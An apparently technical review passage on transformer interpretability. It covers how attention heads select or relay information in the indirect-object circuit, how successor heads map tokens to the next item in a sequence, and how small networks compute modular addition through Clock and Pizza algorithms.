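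| $a$ | $b$ | Position 1 | Position 2 | Head attends to | Head writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | position 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | position 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | position 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | position 2 | 0 |

The head writes $a$ XOR $b$ without an MLP. Before it acts, positions 1 and 2 depend only on $b$ and position 3 depends only on $a$, so no single position determines the XOR under any of the four criteria. Afterward, the new coordinate meets all four, apart from a tiny softmax error. The same head computes AND if position 1 holds 0 and position 2 holds $b$.

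If a researcher freezes the attention pattern from a run where $a = 0$, the head writes $b$ every time and looks like a relay.

If the variable is "which position to read", the head only carries out the choice represented by $a$, which some earlier component produced, because $a$ already fixes the position. This description does not work for the XOR, which depends on $b$ as much as on $a$.

### Testing the reply on the name circuit

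In the name circuit, the signal from the S-inhibition heads acts as $a$, and the two names in the first clause are the stored values. If the reply is right, this signal should control the name movers. Wang and colleagues confirmed that it does by replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs with the outputs those heads produced on altered sentences. The altered sentences varied in which name was repeated and in whether that name first appeared in the original position or in the other name's position. The table gives the logit difference after each replacement, where a negative number means that "John" had the higher logit.

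| Repeated name in the altered sentence | First mention in the original place | First mention in the other place |
|---|---|---|
| "John" | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| "Mary" | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The S-inhibition heads carry information about both the repeated name and its position, but position matters more. In Wang and colleagues' fit to these numbers, position contributes ±2.31 and the name ±0.99.

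The middle row is the most relevant to the reply because its replacement outputs came from sentences that contained neither "Mary" nor "John", so they couldn't have supplied either name. The model still preferred "Mary" when the places matched, and switched to "John" when they didn't. The S-inhibition heads therefore mostly deliver a place to avoid, which the name movers use to pick out a name stored elsewhere.

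*Talking Heads* reports that a single number can control which name a name mover avoids. The experiments split each head's weight matrices into one-dimensional channels and replaced the output of S-inhibition head 8.10 with a fixed vector from one of them. This vector came from the weights, so it contained no information about the sentence. Scaling it in one direction steered name mover 9.9 away from the first name in the sentence, and scaling it in the other steered it away from the second, regardless of which name was repeated. Several S-inhibition heads normally contribute to this signal, and deleting the most important channel from one of them generally reduced the name mover's preference for the right name by only 7 to 14 per cent.

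Earlier heads do produce the condition, as the reply says, but tracing it back leads to another attention pattern. When Wang and colleagues altered the position information in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads, the logit difference fell at least 88 per cent as much as when they altered it in the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. For position information, then, the S-inhibition heads are mainly relays from the second "John" to the word "to".

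Information about the position of the first "John" reaches the second "John" because attention heads at the second find a match. The first "John" can't determine whether the name will be repeated, and the second initially holds only its own name and position. A duplicate-token head compares the two through its queries and keys, and what it writes depends on where it finds the match. If this account is right, the reply only moves the computation from one selection to an earlier one.

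The evidence for the duplicate-token heads' role in the circuit is weaker. On random sequences of tokens, these heads attended strongly to earlier copies of the current token, but Wang and colleagues did not check that their QK circuits detect matching tokens or that their OV maps copy position. They did confirm that the model relies on repetition, by adding a sentence that repeated the right name too, such as "Mary had a good day". The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra mention of the name that was already repeated did not cause a similar increase.

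### Smaller models and earlier stages of training

A model can also exclude a name by means other than selection. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models without MLPs or normalisation on a symbolic version of the task. Each sequence contains three names and a marker, and the model must output the name that occurs once. A one-layer model with one head assigned each of the two distinct names a probability of about one half. With two heads, the model solved the task perfectly.

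In the two-head model, one head writes roughly the sum of the two names and the other roughly the right name minus the wrong one. In coordinates for the right and wrong names, this is

$$(1,1) + (1,-1) = (2,0).$$

Adhikari describes the second head as attending to the third name and to whichever of the first two is not repeated. But in a one-layer model, each key depends only on the token and position it comes from. If the first two names are fixed, the third can raise or lower the attention both receive, but it can't shift attention from one to the other. The attention maps are averages over many pairs of names, which can make the head look more selective than it is.

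The fixed format also allows a solution that does not select names by content. The answer is always the first name plus the second minus the third, as in John + Mary − Mary = John for "John, Mary, Mary". Two heads that always attend to the same positions could compute this by addition and subtraction. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated than necessary because those models learn many tasks at once. The comparison is weak evidence for that, since names in ordinary sentences do not appear in fixed positions.

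A two-layer model with one head per layer relied more on composition. Removing the first head's output from the second head's queries reduced accuracy by nearly 100 per cent, removing it from the values by about 93 per cent, and removing it from the keys by about 27 per cent. The second head therefore depended on the first both to direct its attention and to supply some of what it copied.

Larger models learn to copy names before they learn which one to exclude. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name only 31.7 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. Some of its heads were already copying the repeated name. To test this, Dahiya and Blondin took the value vectors these heads read at the first mention of that name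 and replaced only those with vectors from a sentence that had the other name there. The heads' output moved towards the substituted name. This is more direct evidence of relaying than the copying score, because the replacement changes what the heads read during a real run.

The head that most strongly suppresses the repeated name in the fully trained model was almost inactive at step 2,000. At "to", it gave less than 1 per cent of its attention to the name's second mention, but a thousand steps later it gave 85 per cent. Dahiya and Blondin then copied this head's final weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to 0.849, which closed 35 per cent of the gap to the fully trained model. In the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models, the same procedure closed 68 and 41 per cent of the gap.

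These results separate copying from choosing, because the early models could copy but not choose. They don't show that Pythia chooses the same way GPT-2 small does. The suppressing head's output also directly lowers the logit of the repeated name, so some of the exclusion may happen by subtraction in the residual stream.

### Explaining why a head attends where it does

Path patching shows which heads affect a name mover's query, but not which parts of the stream produce its attention score. The score can be broken down because, before softmax and with normalisation set aside, it is linear in the query position's stream and in the key position's stream. If these are the sums $\sum_m p_m u_m$ and $\sum_n r_n v_n$, the score is

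$$\sum_{m,n} p_m r_n\, u_m^{\top} W_{QK} v_n,$$

plus bias terms, where $W_{QK}$ is the matrix that combines the query and key weights. Each term is the contribution of one pair of directions.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, took the directions from $W_{QK}$ itself. In GPT-2 small, 20 or fewer of a head's 64 pairs of directions usually accounted for a high score, and often two or three were enough. When they used all 64 pairs to measure how much each earlier head contributed to the name movers' queries, many irrelevant heads appeared important. When they used only the relevant pairs, S-inhibition head 8.6 stood out. On the key side, the directions used by name mover 9.9 clearly separated names from other words. Its attention to "Mary" therefore seems to combine a general match for names with a signal to avoid one of them.

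Anthropic researchers instead use learned features, which are directions in the stream that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Their earlier attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another, froze attention patterns to keep those influences linear. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that this often left out the central part of a computation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The old graph showed "Sally" features at the first mention leading to "Sally" in the output, but not why the model attended to that mention.

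The new method lists the pairs of features that contribute most to each attention score, and records which heads carry each influence in the graph. In the "Sally" example, the heads that turn "Sally" into "say Sally" attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle features from what these heads' QK circuits read at "Sally", but left the OV maps' input unchanged. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally".

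In another of Kamath and colleagues' examples, the comparison that decides the answer happens in the attention pattern. Asked to answer yes or no, the model answers "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". One group of heads attends from the colour word to "banana" when the two fit together, and writes a feature for plausible properties. Another group does so when they don't fit, and writes a feature for discordant statements. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to retrieve the banana's colour and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this.

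The inputs from "banana" are not clearly different in the two cases, so the answer depends on which heads attend to it. When Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" with "red" only in the features feeding these heads' queries, attention to "banana" moved from the first group of heads to the second, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads respond in a similar way to correct and incorrect sums such as "18+5=23".

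The method explains individual scores better than whole attention patterns, because softmax normalizes scores across positions and a head may attend to one position mainly because something lowered the scores of the others. Kamath and colleagues also do not know exactly which features the OV maps of the banana heads turn into the heads' outputs.

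## Successor heads: heads that change what they carry

A name mover that reads "Mary" raises the logit of "Mary", but some heads raise the logit of a different word from the one they read. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong et al., 2023) describes heads that read an item in an ordered sequence and promote the next, so that "Monday" leads to "Tuesday" and "January" to "February". The head's OV map, which is linear, performs this step.

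### From one token to the next

Gould and colleagues looked for these heads in the weights. They assumed that a head attends to a single token and followed that token along a short route through the model:

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E).$$

Here $W_E$ gives each token its initial vector, $\text{MLP}_0$ is the first layer's MLP, and $W_U$ is the final readout matrix. The result, called the effective OV circuit, is a table with a column for each token the head might read and a row for each token whose logit it might change. Elhage and colleagues had used the same table without the MLP.

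The test tokens, called the succession dataset, come from eight sequences: the numbers 1 to 200, number words, ordinals such as "first", days, months, the short forms of days and months, and letters. A head passes the test for "Monday" if the column for "Monday" has a larger entry for "Tuesday" than for any other day. A head's successor score is the share of tokens for which it passes, and a successor head is one that passes for more than half. The test compares only members of the same sequence, so "Tuesday" may not be the head's top output overall.

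Successor heads appeared in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including members of the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, though GPT-2 Large had none. They seem to be rare within a model. In Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0 scored eight times as high as the next best head. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) reports a similar outlier, head 9.1, which scored 90.63 per cent on number words, compared with 2.97 per cent for the average head. Given a month, it was also the only head that output the next rank, an ordinal such as "third", so it moved forward one place and switched from months to ordinals.

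The first MLP could do the incrementing before the head acts. To check, Gould and colleagues applied the Tuned Lens, a trained readout that estimates what a model would predict from an intermediate state, to the state after that MLP in GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B. It gave the successor less than 1 per cent of the time. More often it gave common next words, such as "time" after "first" and "morning" after "Sunday". So the MLP's output does not lead to the successor without the head. But the head and $W_U$ together read the successor linearly from that output, so wherever the head passes the test, the successor was already linearly readable before the head acted.

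### What the heads read

The first MLP seems to supply a code for a token's place in its sequence. Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds activations from a few learned directions at a time, on this MLP's outputs in Pythia-1.4B. For each number, they found the direction whose removal most reduced the probability of the successor. On average, 58.5 per cent of the numbers ending in a given digit shared the same most important direction. Taking the most common direction for each digit gave ten features. A linear probe trained only on numerals to predict the last digit also gave the right value for 94 of 102 other items, including number words, months and Roman numerals.

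Editing these features changes what the head outputs. Subtracting the feature for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and adding the feature for 7 makes the head promote "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 53 per cent of cases for months and 89 per cent for the numbers 20 to 29. They mostly failed when the new digit was smaller, because the head promotes later items in a sequence more than earlier ones. For example, changing the 5 in "35" to a 3 gave "43" instead of "34" or even "33". The edits never worked for days or letters. The digit features are therefore only part of what the head uses. These experiments also applied the head's weights to edited vectors without running the rest of the model.

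The successor head also matters on ordinary text. Gould and colleagues replaced the head's direct contribution to Pythia-1.4B's logits with its average and measured how much worse the predictions became. Succession accounted for 38.2 per cent of the benefit the head provided. The same head also helped to complete acronyms, copy earlier words and predict items further along a sequence. On each of 64 prompts that continued a numbered list, it contributed more to the right answer than any other head.

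It is less clear that other models continue sequences this way. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested three models with about a billion active parameters, choosing heads that attended strongly to the latest item in a sequence. In OLMo 1B, disabling the top five lowered accuracy by 81 percentage points, but disabling five random heads in the same layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average. In OLMoE, disabling the chosen heads lowered accuracy by only 2 points, while disabling a group of heads that attends to the previous token lowered it by 58. Xu selected heads by their attention and did not test their OV maps, so these results are a reason for caution about identifying successor heads by attention, but they aren't evidence against the heads that Gould and colleagues found.

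### A linear map can hold any table of single tokens

Linearity does not show that a map is only a relay, because one matrix can send each token to any chosen token, provided the tokens' vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others).

Take the cycle of a traffic light, with green as $(1,0,0)$, yellow as $(0,1,0)$ and red as $(0,0,1)$. The matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

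sends green to yellow, yellow to red and red to green. Each column is the output for one colour, so changing the columns gives any of the 27 possible functions from three colours to three colours. Copying is just the case where each column names its own colour. The tokens don't need to have a coordinate each. If $E$ has their vectors as its columns, independence guarantees a matrix $E^{+}$ with $E^{+}E = I$. For any desired outputs, written as the columns of $V$, the map $W = VE^{+}$ then gives $WE = V$.

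A whole vocabulary can't meet the condition, because models have far more tokens than dimensions. An OV map's rank, the number of independent directions its outputs span, also can't exceed the size of the head's own subspace, often 64 or 128 dimensions. The succession dataset has 1,041 tokens, so a head of that size can't store an independent entry for each.

Succession needs much less than that. If $n$ items are evenly spaced around a circle in two dimensions, rotating by one step sends each item to the next. If the readout then compares the result with each item's own vector, the correct item scores 1. With three items, the others score −0.5, but with twelve months, the correct month's neighbours score 0.87, so a smaller error can change the answer. Extra dimensions can widen this gap, and features that many tokens share, such as those for last digits, let a small map cover a long list.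 *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) treats succession as a behaviour that needs more than one output direction, and points out that methods which describe attention one direction at a time split succession across many learned features.

### Why two tokens are different

When a head with a fixed attention pattern reads two tokens, it looks each one up separately and adds the results. The logit of a possible answer $c$ then has the form

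$$L_c(a,b) = f_c(a) + g_c(b).$$

This rules out moving $b$ steps forward from item $a$ on a cycle of $n$ items. For a given $a$, each answer $c$ is right for exactly one $b$, and for a given $b$, it is right for exactly one $a$. The sum of the right answer's logit over all $n^2$ pairs therefore contains every $f_c(a)$ and every $g_c(b)$ exactly once. The logit of the answer one step too far sums to the same total, because it contains the same terms. So the right answer can't have a higher logit than its neighbour on every pair, however many heads with fixed patterns contribute.

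A head with a fixed pattern can answer "What comes after August?", but because months wrap around, it cannot answer questions like "What month is six months after August?" correctly for every month and every number of steps. Ordinary addition doesn't have this problem, because a logit of $2c(a+b) - c^2$ has the required form and is highest at $c = a+b$.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B uses an MLP for the harder question. They could swap the month and the number of steps separately at the last token just before the layer 18 MLP, with more than 95 per cent accuracy. Just after that MLP, the accuracy for the month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could swap the answer instead. They traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the MLP, which add six and eight to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into "February".

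A head can also combine two inputs by varying its attention, as in the XOR example with selection. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences of a set length. Three heads in layer 18 read the token that stores the target length, and their combined output is strongest just before the sentence should end. Their queries encode the current position and their keys the target length, so the comparison happens in the attention pattern. Dunefsky and colleagues chose these heads by output size, which is weaker evidence than disabling them one by one. Their swaps do show that the length stored at that token no longer matters after layer 18.

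### A change of code or a change of token?

A token determines the value of any function of that token alone. So in a prompt such as "If this is Monday, the next is", *the next day* meets all four criteria at "Monday", before the successor head acts. The token determines it, a linear readout can recover it, swapping "Monday" for "Thursday" changes the answer to "Friday", and each next day corresponds to one state. The head therefore relays the next day, by the definitions of relay and compute used so far.

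A sceptic could go further and deny that the head changes the content it carries. Every OV map rewrites its content in coordinates that some later component can use, and even a name mover recodes the name it copies. Perhaps a successor head still writes "Monday", but in a different code that we call "Tuesday".

Whether a head copies a token or changes it depends on whether the later component that reads its output responds to it as the same token or a different one, so the head's matrix alone isn't enough to tell. Let $e_i$ be the stored vector for day $i$, and $u_i$ the vector that makes the final readout promote day $i$. A copying head sends $e_i$ to $u_i$, and a successor head sends $e_i$ to $u_{i+1}$. If we could rename the outputs freely, either head could pass for the other. But the readout has fixed weights, and it responds to $u_{\text{Tuesday}}$ by raising "Tuesday" whichever component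 wrote it.

Gould and colleagues trained a separate linear map to rewrite the first MLP's output so that the final readout would recover the same token. It succeeded on 97.4 per cent of 1,000 tokens held out from training. A linear map can therefore change the code without changing the token. The successor head starts from the same vectors and writes for the same readout, but the readout then recovers the next token in the sequence. The sceptic is right that the head translates between codes, but it also moves one step along the sequence.

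The two operations don't separate cleanly in the weights. Gould and colleagues also split token vectors into one part for the place in the sequence and another for the kind of sequence, then recombined parts from different tokens. With the translating map, the readout recovered the intended token every time on held-out pairs. With the successor head, it recovered the intended successor 90 per cent of the time, but only 12.5 per cent when the place came from a Roman numeral. The head apparently reads some directions that the translating map doesn't use.

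Applying this test requires knowing which component reads the head's output. For successor heads, that is mostly the final readout. Succession made up 38.2 per cent of the head's benefit through the direct path to the logits, but only 6.5 per cent of its benefit through later components. If a head's output mainly fed another head's queries, a researcher would have to find out how the second head responds when other components write the same vector.

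### Placing other heads

The same test extends to other relations between words. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) scores a head on a list of word pairs, such as countries and their capitals, by how often the second word is among the head's top outputs for the first. This score is close to the copying score for name movers when the list pairs each name with itself, and close to the successor score when it pairs each day with the next.

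Two heads that attend to much the same tokens can produce different outputs if their OV maps differ. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from DCPythia-6.9B, a model whose heads can use one another's attention patterns. The prompt says that Michelle has a burger, Helen a papaya and Carol a cannon, then asks for the kind of thing Michelle owns. Two heads in the same layer treat the object differently. Head 16.2 tends to copy it, while head 16.11 turns it into its class. With only its own attention pattern, 16.11 attended most to "cannon", but when it also used the patterns of 16.2 and another head, it attended most to "burger", which its OV map turns into "food".

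Unlike succession, mapping objects to their classes can send several words to the same word. For example, "burger" and "pizza" can both map to "food". If head 16.11 writes the same vector for both, the merging criterion is first met at its output, and the head computes the class under that criterion. The head is still a relay under the information criterion, which was already met at "burger". Xiao and colleagues inspected the top ten words the head produces for a given input. This shows that the head changes the token, but not whether it merges the states.

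A head can also have an elaborate attention pattern but an OV map that only copies. Luger and colleagues used their HeadVis tool to examine a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that matches rhymes. It attends from "gleam", the last word of a line, back to the line break after "dream". The queries carry a feature for the "ee" sound at the end of a line, and the keys carry one for a line break after that sound. The OV map then turns "the current token is a line break" into a prediction of a line break, as in an ordinary induction head.

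## Modular addition: one sum built across attention, MLP and readout

Modular addition gives the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $p$. Heads with fixed attention patterns can't compute this, so a transformer that does needs a non-linear step somewhere. Researchers have found that step in small transformers trained on the task. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, recovered most of the algorithm from the weights of a one-layer model with four heads, 512 MLP neurons and no normalisation. The model takes $a$, $b$ and an equals sign as input, and scores every possible answer $c$ at the equals sign. They trained it with $p = 113$ on 30 per cent of the pairs. It memorised these quickly, but took about 10,000 passes through the training data to generalise to the others, a delay known as grokking.

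### One frequency, step by step

The embedding places each number on a circle. Choose a whole number $k$, called the frequency, and let $w = 2\pi k/p$. The number $a$ becomes the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, so adding 1 is a rotation by the angle $w$, and $p$ such steps lead back to the start. To add two numbers, the model has to add their angles, which requires products:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

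$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

Attention brings both points to the equals sign, and attention and the MLP together supply the products. The final weights then score each candidate $c$ by

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc.$$

This last step is linear, because $\cos wc$ and $\sin wc$ are constants for any given candidate. The score reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.

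An example is $1 + 3$ modulo 5 with $k = 1$, where each step is 72 degrees. The number 1 is at $(0.31, 0.95)$ and 3 is at $(-0.81, -0.59)$. The first identity gives $-0.25 + 0.56 = 0.31$ and the second gives $-0.77 - 0.18 = -0.95$. The point $(0.31, -0.95)$ is at 288 degrees, the position of 4. The table shows each candidate's score at this frequency and at $k = 2$.

| Candidate $c$ | Score at $k=1$ | Score at $k=2$ | Total |
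|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The second frequency widens the gap between 4 and its neighbours, which matters much more with 113 candidates. At $k = 14$, a candidate 8 away from the right answer scores 0.998, but at $k = 35$ it scores −0.990. The model that Nanda and colleagues analysed adds up the scores from five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

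### Which heads multiply

Each head at the equals sign gives almost no attention to the equals sign itself, so its weights on $a$ and $b$ add up to one. Let $A$ be the weight on $a$, and let $v(a)$ and $v(b)$ be what the OV map produces from the two numbers. The head writes

$$A\,v(a) + (1-A)\,v(b) = \tfrac12\big(v(a)+v(b)\big) + \big(A-\tfrac12\big)\big(v(a)-v(b)\big).$$

If $A$ is always ½, the second term vanishes and the head only averages. In the trained model, $A$ varies with the input. For each head, Nanda and colleagues fitted it with a constant ½ plus the difference between a wave in $a$ and the same wave in $b$, which explained at least 97.9 per cent of the variance. Suppose the varying part is $\gamma(\cos wa - \cos wb)$ and one coordinate of $v(a)$ is $\sin wa$. The second term is then

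$$\gamma(\cos wa - \cos wb)(\sin wa - \sin wb).$$

Multiplying this out gives $-\gamma \sin w(a+b)$ plus terms that depend on $a$ alone or $b$ alone. A head can therefore produce part of the sum without an MLP, in the same way as the head that computed XOR by selection.

Only two of the four heads do this, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The attention patterns of the other two also vary with the input, but in opposite directions, and their OV maps are almost the same. When one puts weight $A$ on $a$, the other puts $1-A$ on it. Each head appears to multiply when examined alone, but the products cancel when the two outputs are added, leaving $v(a) + v(b)$, so the pair only gathers the two inputs. Nanda and colleagues suggest that this pair amplifies the embeddings, which training keeps small by penalising large weights.

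Frequencies 14, 41 and 42 also reach the equals sign mainly through this pair. At those frequencies the MLP has to supply the products, whereas at 35 and 52 attention supplies some of them. So attention does more of the computing at some frequencies than at others, even within one network.

### Evidence from the weights and from ablations

The readout is the best-established part of the algorithm. The combined weights from the MLP neurons to the logits reduce almost entirely to ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. When Nanda and colleagues projected the neurons' activations onto these directions, cosines and sines of $w(a+b)$ explained between 93.2 and 98.2 per cent of the variance. Of the 512 neurons, 433 were well described by sines, cosines and their products at a single frequency.

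The researchers removed or replaced these parts to check that the model relies on them. Before these changes, the test loss was $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, while assigning equal probability to all 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the model | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the parts of the neurons' activations that depend on $a+b$ | $5.5 \times 10^{-8}$ |
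| Keep only the ten readout directions | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Remove the ten readout directions | 5.27 |
| Remove the attention heads' output | 24.3 |

Some of these changes lowered the loss, but the large increases are more informative because the model was already almost perfect. The result also held in four other training runs. Removing the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all the other frequencies lowered it.

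Another ablation shows why a large effect is poor evidence about what a path carries. When Nanda and colleagues removed the direct path around the attention layer, so that the MLP received only the heads' output, the loss rose to 19.1. At the equals sign, that path carries the same vector for every input, so it gives the MLP no information about $a$ or $b$. The neurons probably use it as a constant offset.

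### Where the sum is determined

Let $s$ be the sum modulo $p$. Neither input's embedding fixes $s$ under any of the four criteria.

After attention, the state at the equals sign meets the swap criterion. The model computes its answer from that state, and no information arrives from other positions after the only attention layer. A swapped-in state therefore determines the answer, so the swap succeeds as often as the model is right. The state must then also contain enough information to determine $s$. Averaging alone can achieve this, because the midpoint of two points on a circle identifies the pair unless the points are exactly opposite, which can't happen when $p$ is odd.

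For a variable with many values, the natural linear readout gives each candidate its own weighted sum and picks the largest. If attention is constant, this fails for the same reason that heads with fixed patterns can't add months. That argument doesn't apply to the two multiplying heads, so whether a linear readout could work in the trained model remains open. But the model's accuracy stayed the same when Nanda and colleagues cut the path that carries the attention output around the MLP, so the model does not rely on a readout at this stage.

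After the MLP, a linear readout of the neurons succeeds, because the model's own final weights are one. Merging still fails because the neurons' activations also contain terms that depend on $a$ and $b$ in other ways, so pairs with the same sum produce different states. Those differences mostly disappear when the output weights project the activations onto the ten readout directions.

| Site | Information | Swap | Linear readout | Merging |
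|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either input's embedding | no | no | no | no |
| Equals sign after attention | yes | yes | no with constant attention, otherwise open | no |
| MLP neurons | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The ten readout directions | yes | yes | yes | approximately |

The attention layer therefore computes $s$ under the information and swap criteria. Under the linear readout criterion, the MLP is the first step with clear evidence of success. Under the merging criterion, the computation is complete only after a linear projection, and even then a few per cent of the variance remains.

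The network never represents the sum $s$ as a single number. After the MLP, it encodes $s$ as one point on each of five circles, using ten coordinates spread across hundreds of neurons. No weighted sum of these coordinates equals $s$, because writing $s$ as a sum of waves requires all 56 frequencies. The logits are 113 separate scores, and a single value appears only when a procedure outside the network picks the highest one.

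Later work often doesn't separate the roles of attention and the MLP. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) adapts the task so that several "languages" have their own number tokens but share the transformer's body. It describes attention and the MLP as jointly combining the coordinates. For this network, that is more accurate than attributing the whole sum to either layer.

### Clocks and pizzas

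Training can also produce a network whose attention cannot multiply. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was constant, using $p = 59$. In their account, attention does the multiplying in the algorithm they call the Clock. In the other algorithm, the Pizza, attention only averages the two points, and the MLP works from their midpoint, inside the circle.

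For $1+3$ modulo 5, the midpoint is $(-0.25, 0.18)$, at an angle of 144 degrees. The answer, 4, is at 288 degrees, so the MLP has to double the angle. It can do this approximately because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and a similar difference approximates $\sin 2t$. Two ReLU neurons can compute each absolute value, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. A simple version of this method, from Zhong and colleagues, turns the midpoint into about $(0.07, -0.26)$. Candidate 4 then scores 0.27, ahead of 3 with 0.10.

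The same recipe gives $2+2$ a score of 0.86 for candidate 4. Both points are in the same place, so their midpoint is on the circle instead of well inside it. In general, the Pizza's score is approximately

$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The first factor depends on the distance between the inputs, so at a single frequency, pairs with the same sum still have different states after the MLP and different logits. The Pizza algorithm therefore fails the merging criterion until the highest score is chosen. Pairs that are nearly opposite on the circle have weak scores, and the network compensates by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent. With three circles, it was 91.4 per cent.

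The extra factor also provides a test. The right answer's logit depended strongly on $a-b$ in the constant-attention network but not in the standard one. After Zhong and colleagues isolated a circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. A second test compares how a logit responds to small changes in each input's embedding. A network that averages the embeddings treats the two inputs alike, so the responses should match. Their average similarity was 99.4 per cent in the constant-attention network and 33.4 per cent in the standard one.

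Zhong and colleagues then varied attention between the two extremes. They replaced each attention matrix $M$ with

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha) J,$$

where $J$ is a matrix of ones and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (constant attention) to 1 (learned attention). They trained many one-layer networks with random values of $\alpha$. Networks with low values mostly learned the Pizza and those with high values mostly learned the Clock, with a sharp change between them. In wider networks the change came at a higher $\alpha$. Zhong and colleagues think this is because extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention, whose weights remain single numbers.

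This comparison covers only networks that placed the numbers on circles, which were 34 per cent of the trained one-layer transformers. The others used lines or more complicated curves that nobody has fully explained. Some networks also fell between the two algorithms, perhaps using Clocks on some circles and Pizzas on others.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that both types of network follow the same algorithm and that the pure Clock does not arise naturally. They trained 703 networks of each type and examined what the MLP neurons receive. With both learned and constant attention, most neurons receive a wave in $a$ plus the same wave in $b$, which is a linear reading of the midpoint. They found this pattern even in the trained network that Zhong and colleagues had released as an example of the Clock.

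The results of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues fit a difference of degree between the two types of network better than complete equivalence. They report that some neurons in the learned-attention networks also receive a term in $a+b$, so attention acts as a weak non-linearity. The test based on small changes to the inputs still separated the two types strongly on average, although individual networks overlapped. This agrees with the weights that Nanda and colleagues analysed, where two heads multiplied and two did not.

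In a pure Clock, attention would write the cosine and sine of $w(a+b)$. All four criteria would hold immediately after attention, and the MLP could at most relay the sum. In a Pizza, linear readout first holds after the MLP. Networks trained on the same task can therefore divide the computation differently between attention and the MLP. Those with learned attention seem to lie between these two cases.

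### Multiplication and a proposed routing phase

Multiplication modulo a prime can reuse the addition algorithm. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained the same kind of transformer to multiply the numbers from 1 to 112 modulo 113. Each of these numbers is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. The embedding arranges the numbers on circles by exponent, so it works as a lookup table from numbers to exponents. The model then adds the exponents at four key frequencies, and 96.9 per cent of the MLP neurons responded mainly to one frequency.

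The frequencies of the neurons' activations don't establish which layer adds the exponents, because the activations come after both attention and the MLP. Nguyen's summary assigns the trigonometry to the MLP, while the detailed derivation assigns it to attention and the MLP together.

Routing is clearer in *Assign and Add* (2026), where a two-layer transformer looks up the values assigned to variables and adds them. The paper describes a modified induction head that retrieves the values and sends them to an MLP, which computes the modular sum. Each value is already fixed where the text assigns it, so the head relays it. However, the model's design encourages this division, because the first layer has no MLP and the only one comes after the second attention layer.

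*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious routing hypothesis for multiplication modulo 165, which is $3 \times 5 \times 11$. Multiplying by a multiple of 3 erases the other number's remainder modulo 3, so the model can't treat every multiplication as a reversible rotation. The paper sorts the numbers into eight classes according to which of the three primes divide them. Under this hypothesis, the model first routes the product into a subspace for its class, and the readout then scores the candidates within that class.

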